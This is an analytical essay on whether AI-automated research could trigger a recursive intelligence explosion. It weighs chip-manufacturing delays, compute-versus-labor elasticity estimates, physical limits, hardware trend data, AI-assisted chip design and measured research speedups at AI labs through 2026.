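How much of the work faster computers can't speed up depends on how chips are made. Designing an advanced processor usually takes two years or more. Much of this is thinking, simulation and checking, which faster researchers with faster computers could shorten. A silicon wafer then goes through hundreds of processing steps, often more than a thousand, over about three months. Cutting, packaging and testing the chips adds several weeks. A new factory takes roughly two to four years to build and equip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

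One pass through a factory therefore takes about an eighth of a two-year doubling. If engineers need a second pass to correct mistakes found in the first chips, the two passes take about six months, and computing power can grow no more than fourfold a year. Developing a new manufacturing process takes many more passes, since engineers change a step, wait for the wafers and then decide what to change next. Eight passes in sequence would take the full two years.

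Some of this time could be saved fairly easily. Wafers spend much of their three months waiting for machines, and manufacturers already rush urgent ones through much faster. Engineers can test a single step without finishing the wafer. Better simulation could replace some experiments, as Jed, the former Intel engineer, described for chip design. But depositing, etching and heating thin layers of material takes a certain time whoever plans the work, and that time does not halve when chips double in speed.

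Factories cause a different kind of delay. A company can start building the next one before the last is finished, so factories that take three years to build can still support a two-year doubling time, as long as engineers know roughly what the next factory has to do. Planning ahead becomes harder as progress speeds up. If doublings came every ten weeks, a factory that took three years to build would be about 15 generations out of date when it opened. The industry would have to upgrade existing factories continually or build new ones much faster, and both depend on construction and machine tools as much as on thought.

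For this reason, recent work on accelerating AI research concentrates on software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that a company can put an improved AI system to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. The longest delays in software are the training runs for new models, which can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this wait by improving a model after its main training or by finding more efficient training methods, but the paper found no direct evidence of how much of the wait they can avoid.

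### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Researchers can also manage with fewer experiments if they think harder about which ones to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. In AI research, the inputs are labor, which AI could supply, and computing power for experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a fixed amount of computing. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing limits the pace of research even with unlimited labor.

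Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that limit with a standard formula in which labor and computing start with equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress with unlimited labor (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The elasticity of substitution between labor and machinery in American manufacturing is about 0.7, by one estimate. If the same value held for AI research, AI software could improve at most about six times faster than it does now. Small differences in the elasticity change this limit a great deal, so an estimate from another industry is a poor guide.

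Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that companies try to get research done as cheaply as possible. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company buys much more of it per employee if it can easily replace labor with computing, but hardly any more if it needs the two in fixed proportions. The elasticity is the percentage change in computing per employee for each 1% change in the relative price.

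This gave an elasticity of substitution between computing and labor of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, the two are strong substitutes, and a shortage of computing would not stop AI researchers from accelerating progress.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers may have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the largest ones. As those models grow, the same amount of computing supports fewer useful experiments. This version therefore uses the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run as the input, and adjusts the estimate for the computing that goes into training. The elasticity came out at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without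 extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because they use different prices. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. The first version uses the price of a calculation, which fell relative to wages, so companies were shifting toward the input that had become cheaper, as they would if computing and researchers were substitutes. The second uses the price of an experiment close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew faster than calculations got cheaper, so this price rose faster than wages, and companies were spending more on computing because they could not do without it.

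The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version adjusts for training computing. Under their assumption, holding that fixed also fixes research computing, so only the number of employees can vary. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The level of the ratio is also doubtful, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

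The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but 0.89 is below the threshold, though within about one standard error of it.

If software can be improved only through experiments at the largest scale, thinking faster does little to speed up research. Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is below 1, software could improve explosively on fixed hardware only if new improvements became easier to find as software got better. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

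Forethought gives several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks. Most economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to machinery varies only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labor many thousands of times. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them think faster or better. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of ability. Finally, software progress did not slow over a ten-year period in which the number of very large experiments the world's computers could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, though growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden part of the effect.

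The note concludes that the elasticity is probably between about 0.83 and 1, so limited computing power would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration but could stop it later. Its author gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training computing 100,000-fold within a year. Much of this depends on judging what unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could do with today's chips, which nobody has been able to test.

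If the elasticity is exactly 1, research speed has no ceiling, but limited computing can still prevent acceleration. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider this case with computing accounting for about two-thirds of research effort. Labor accounts for the other third, so the return to adding researchers is about a third of what it would be if computing grew too, which is too low for acceleration. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill adjusted r for chips in the same way, lowering it to allow for inputs other than thinking. It stayed above 1, but the adjustment is correct only if the elasticity is 1. If thinking and factory experiments are complements, chip research has a speed limit whatever r is.

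Some improvements in software may also be useful only with more hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve an AI system only until they reach a level set by the computing available for training. Further advances in algorithms would then not improve the system until someone built more chips.

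The same paper roughly checks whether better AI already speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing. It measures ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. On its assumptions, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, and the company's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure below 9%. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the average may understate what the latest models contribute.

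Better data would narrow these disagreements. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with both.

### Physical limits

Even if researchers removed every delay, physics would limit how fast they could think. One limit is the energy needed to erase information, which at room temperature is at least 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. Current AI chips use somewhat less than 10^−12 joules for each arithmetic operation. If an operation erases about a thousand bits, chips could become a few hundred thousand times more efficient before they reached this limit. That is not far from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's estimate that computing could improve about another millionfold.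 In principle, a computer that never erased information could avoid the limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

The speed of light limits individual minds more directly. Nerve fibers carry signals at roughly 1 to 100 meters a second, and light is 3 million to 300 million times faster. A brain-sized machine whose parts had to exchange signals as often per thought as the brain's do could not think a billion times faster than a person. Yudkowsky's researchers reach that speed after 30 doublings, so by then each of their minds would have to be between half a millimeter and five centimeters across. By Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's computing power, such a mind would perform 10^23 to 10^26 operations a second. Even if each operation erased only one bit, the mind would give off between 300 watts and 300 kilowatts of heat.

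## Has machine help shortened the doubling time of computing so far?

Machine help has not clearly shortened the doubling time of computing hardware. Transistor density, supercomputer speed and energy efficiency all double more slowly than they once did. Computing per dollar may have sped up a little, but the evidence covers only three years. AI tools now speed up AI research at the leading companies, probably by less than a factor of two overall. However, people still direct the research, and the recursive argument concerns what happens after machines take over most of it.

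### Hardware since 1998

Between 1998 and 2006, chip makers went through four generations of manufacturing, from features nominally 250 nanometers wide to 65. Each generation fitted roughly twice as many transistors into the same area, so density doubled about every two years. Nvidia's largest graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that later became standard for AI, carried 1.4 million transistors per square millimeter in 2006, 25 million in 2016 and 98 million in 2022. The doubling time lengthened from about 2.4 years between 2006 and 2016 to about three years between 2016 and 2022.

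Growth in supercomputer speed has slowed too. On the Top500 list, which ranks the world's fastest machines, the top machine passed 10^12 calculations a second in 1997, 10^15 in 2008 and 10^18 in 2022. The first thousandfold gain took 11 years and the second took 14, even though the machines became far more expensive.

The researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the computing done per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports a doubling every three years for the GPUs used in machine learning. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* counts only the leading chips and reports a doubling every two years. Both doubling times are longer than Koomey's.

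| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area, leading manufacturing processes | 1998–2006 | about 2 years |
| Transistors per area, Nvidia's largest chips | 2006–2016 | 2.4 years |
| Transistors per area, Nvidia's largest chips | 2016–2022 | 3.0 years |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 1997–2008 | 13 months |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 2008–2022 | 17 months |
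| Computing per unit of energy, computers in general | 1946–2009 | 1.6 years |
| Computing per watt, machine learning GPUs | 2010–2023 | 3.0 years |
| Computing per dollar, machine learning GPUs | 2010–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Only the last two rows suggest a speedup. For the newer figure, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The 90% range for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, includes the older figure of 2.1.

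The growth was also very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, a rate at which doubling takes 12 years. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so one product generation accounts for most of the gain.

A longer comparison shows no change of pace. Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, a doubling every 14 months. That is close to "Huang's law", a claim about GPUs for which Epoch AI lists a doubling time of 1.08 years (about 13 months). But the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar doubled about every 21 months, the same rate as in the sales data.

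These figures can rule out a large effect of machine help but not a small one. Under Moravec's equation for people and computers working together, computers that contributed a tenth as much as people would shorten the doubling time by about a tenth, which is too little to detect in data this noisy. An equal contribution would halve the doubling time, which would be easy to see. But the equation assumes that research gets no harder, so better tools could have contributed a lot and only kept the pace from falling further. Most chips sold by 2025 came from designs that engineers had begun years earlier, so the AI tools of 2026 had no part in them.

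### How machines help to design chips

Engineers relied on computers to design chips long before 1998. By the 1990s, a designer described what a circuit should do in register-transfer level (RTL) code. One program turned the code into logic gates, another placed the gates and routed the wires between them, and simulators checked the timing. Damien Sullivan said this loop, in which computers help design new computers, was already running.

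Design tools were not raising designers' productivity as fast as chips were growing. The American semiconductor industry estimated in its 1997 roadmap that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number one designer could handle was growing by 21%. Companies made up the difference by using larger teams and reusing old circuits. Although the tools were improving quickly, design still took more and more people, much as Hanson and William Kitchen had argued.

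In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* on a program, later named AlphaChip, that learned by trial and error where to place a chip's large blocks of memory. They wrote that in less than six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that three generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, have used its layouts.

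Other specialists disputed that the method was better than existing software. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and reported in 2023 that a commercial program and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, usually did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper left out information needed to check its results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not first trained the program on other chips and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* published an addendum that year and did not retract the paper.

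Both sides had something at stake, since Google was defending its own work and Synopsys sells competing tools. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough for real chips, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. Even on Google's account, AlphaChip handles only one step in developing a chip. People still decide what the chip should do, write and check its logic, and develop the manufacturing process.

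In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to programs and circuits, and automatic tests select the ones that help. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quotes the announcement. AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a 1% saving equals about ten days of ordinary hardware progress.

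A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. One of its circuits went into the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a problem people had previously spent months on.

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of a whole chip project. According to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped its engineers take Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models, from initial design to tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in nine months. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that the nine months started with the first RTL code, which excludes earlier planning. Jon Peddie Research gives roughly 16 months, probably from an earlier starting point, and calls even that unusually fast for a company's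 first chip.

OpenAI does not estimate how long the project would have taken without AI. Its models helped shrink the arithmetic circuits and shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and checking. They also wrote programs for the finished chip, some of which ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts, though only for selected parts of one language model. In November 2026, OpenAI reported further circuit improvements for Jalapeño and work with the chip company AMD.

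AMD's designers roughly doubled their productivity and halved the time to final approval of a design, according to Synopsys (2026), which supplied the AI tools and so has a reason to advertise them. Architect Labs, a start-up, automated more of the work. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, reports that the start-up's AI system produced the RTL, tests and software for an AI accelerator in under two weeks. The result is a prototype on a programmable chip, which engineers can reconfigure without making new silicon, so the project did not include manufacturing a chip.

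Nearly all of these gains are in arranging transistors, while density depends mainly on making them smaller. Chip makers use heavy computation to design the masks that print circuits onto silicon, but a new manufacturing process still requires months of factory trials. If AI cut design time from two years to nine months, a company could release chips more often, but several in a row would have to use the same process. The improvement would then come from better arrangement, and Moore warned in 1975 that gains from this kind of cleverness run out.

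### Software is getting cheaper much faster

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. Other estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, and another that found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

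Moore's law describes the cost of a component or, loosely, of a calculation, whereas the cost of a benchmark score also depends on how many calculations a model needs to reach it. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, they account for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of nearly nine to explain. The likely sources are more efficient models, better software for running them, small models trained on the answers of large ones, and price competition.

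The measure also tracks only the price of repeating what AI could already do, and the next level of ability may start out as expensive as the last one did. For the recursive argument, a 13-fold fall in price would mean that a laboratory could afford 13 times as many machine researchers of a given ability, but they would not necessarily think any faster.

Nor does a fast fall in cost show that machines are causing it. Human researchers were responsible for much of the progress behind these estimates. To detect a contribution from AI, METR looked for a change of slope in 2026 in the records of seven problems where people have measured algorithms for years, and found no clear acceleration:

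- Stockfish, the chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013. Its developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.
- In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems had made five credited contributions, a fairly small share of the total progress.
- AI set the latest accepted record in a similar contest for image recognition, cutting the time by about 23%. Gains of that size were not unusual in the contest's history.

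By contrast, METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, of which AI had found at least 18. AI can therefore speed up a field enough for the change to show in public records. METR suggests that algorithms may be harder for AI, that companies may have spent less on them, or that laboratories may be keeping their discoveries secret. Secrecy is quite likely for discoveries that make AI training cheaper.

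### How much faster is AI research?

Evidence from inside the laboratories points to a moderate speedup. The largest figures come from narrow tests. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. In April 2026 its model achieved a 52-fold speedup on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. METR (2026) warns that agents in such tests may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized programs that leading laboratories use.

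Broader measures are harder to interpret. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Code per engineer at the company had risen eightfold, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gave a personal estimate of how much more research that represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and only coding has sped up, their output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8, under a standard economic formula.

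The result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other kinds of work. If it replaces them poorly, researchers spend less of their time coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding more than 20 times faster, and the time they save leaves the productivity estimate almost unchanged. Code quality matters more. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5.

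That figure is for researchers' labor, but AI research also needs computing power. In a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, the rate of overall progress is proportional to labor raised to the power of 0.55. Researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would then make AI research about 1.7 times as fast. To double its speed, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

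In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the speedup from AI fell "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of that assessment, adds that several early claims of large gains from AI did not hold up when the company investigated them. Anthropic also thought that doubling its pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that speeding up researchers 40-fold would do much more than double the pace. Greenblatt's formula gives a factor of 7.6. They disagree about how strongly computing power limits research, and outside data have not settled the question.

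Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work are a poor substitute for measurement. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since, but people may still misjudge their effect. Epoch AI instead had language models estimate how long each contribution to OpenAI's public Codex software would have taken an engineer without AI. On 8% of the days when someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total was more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

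OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, research labor would have quadrupled. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still required someone to step in at least once. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind these figures as the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

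### Checking the forecasts

The hardware forecasts of the 1990s were fairly accurate. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, which happened in 2005. He predicted 10^17 by 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time, and it was reached in 2018. In 1996 Yudkowsky allowed 25 years for computers to reach 10^17, which was slightly too cautious.

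He then added three years of recursion and arrived at infinite computing power in about 2025. That did not happen, partly because nobody in 2018 had the software to make a supercomputer that matched his estimate of the brain's power do a researcher's job. The longer version of his argument predicted human-equivalent computers around 2035, and it is too early to judge that prediction. In 2026, machines do some of a researcher's work far faster than a person but still need supervision on other parts.

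Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. By some standards, it has already begun to arrive. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the only one of the mathematician Stephen Smale's eighteen "problems for the next century" that METR lists as solved with AI.

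Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to drive progress, and AI does not yet drive it on its own. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, and it judged the later Mythos 5.1 to be well below their level too. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds on time, Vinge's predicted range of dates will probably look very accurate.

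### Which conditions hold in late 2026?

Recursive Moore's law assumes that machines do the research, which is only partly true. At Anthropic, AI agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments, but people choose the problems and judge the results. Very little of what OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. In chip research, machines do much of the detailed design work, but people still have to develop new manufacturing processes in factories.

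New chips also do not speed up researchers in the way the argument requires. They mostly let a laboratory run more agents, while the human part of the work goes at its old pace. Two more premises fail because each doubling of chip density has taken more research than the last and factory work has not sped up in step with the chips. The premise that there is no physical limit is the best supported, since researchers still expect large gains before chips reach one.

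Hardware's slow progress so far therefore cannot refute a prediction about fully automated research. But engineers have had machine help for decades, so the slow progress is evidence against the idea that any amount of such help soon produces visible runaway growth.

An acceleration would probably appear first in AI software, but its cause will be hard to identify. Kwa estimates that computing power for AI triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises the effective input to research about 1.6-fold a year even if AI contributes nothing to the work. A shorter doubling time for software would be evidence of recursion only if the extra chips and staff could not fully explain it.
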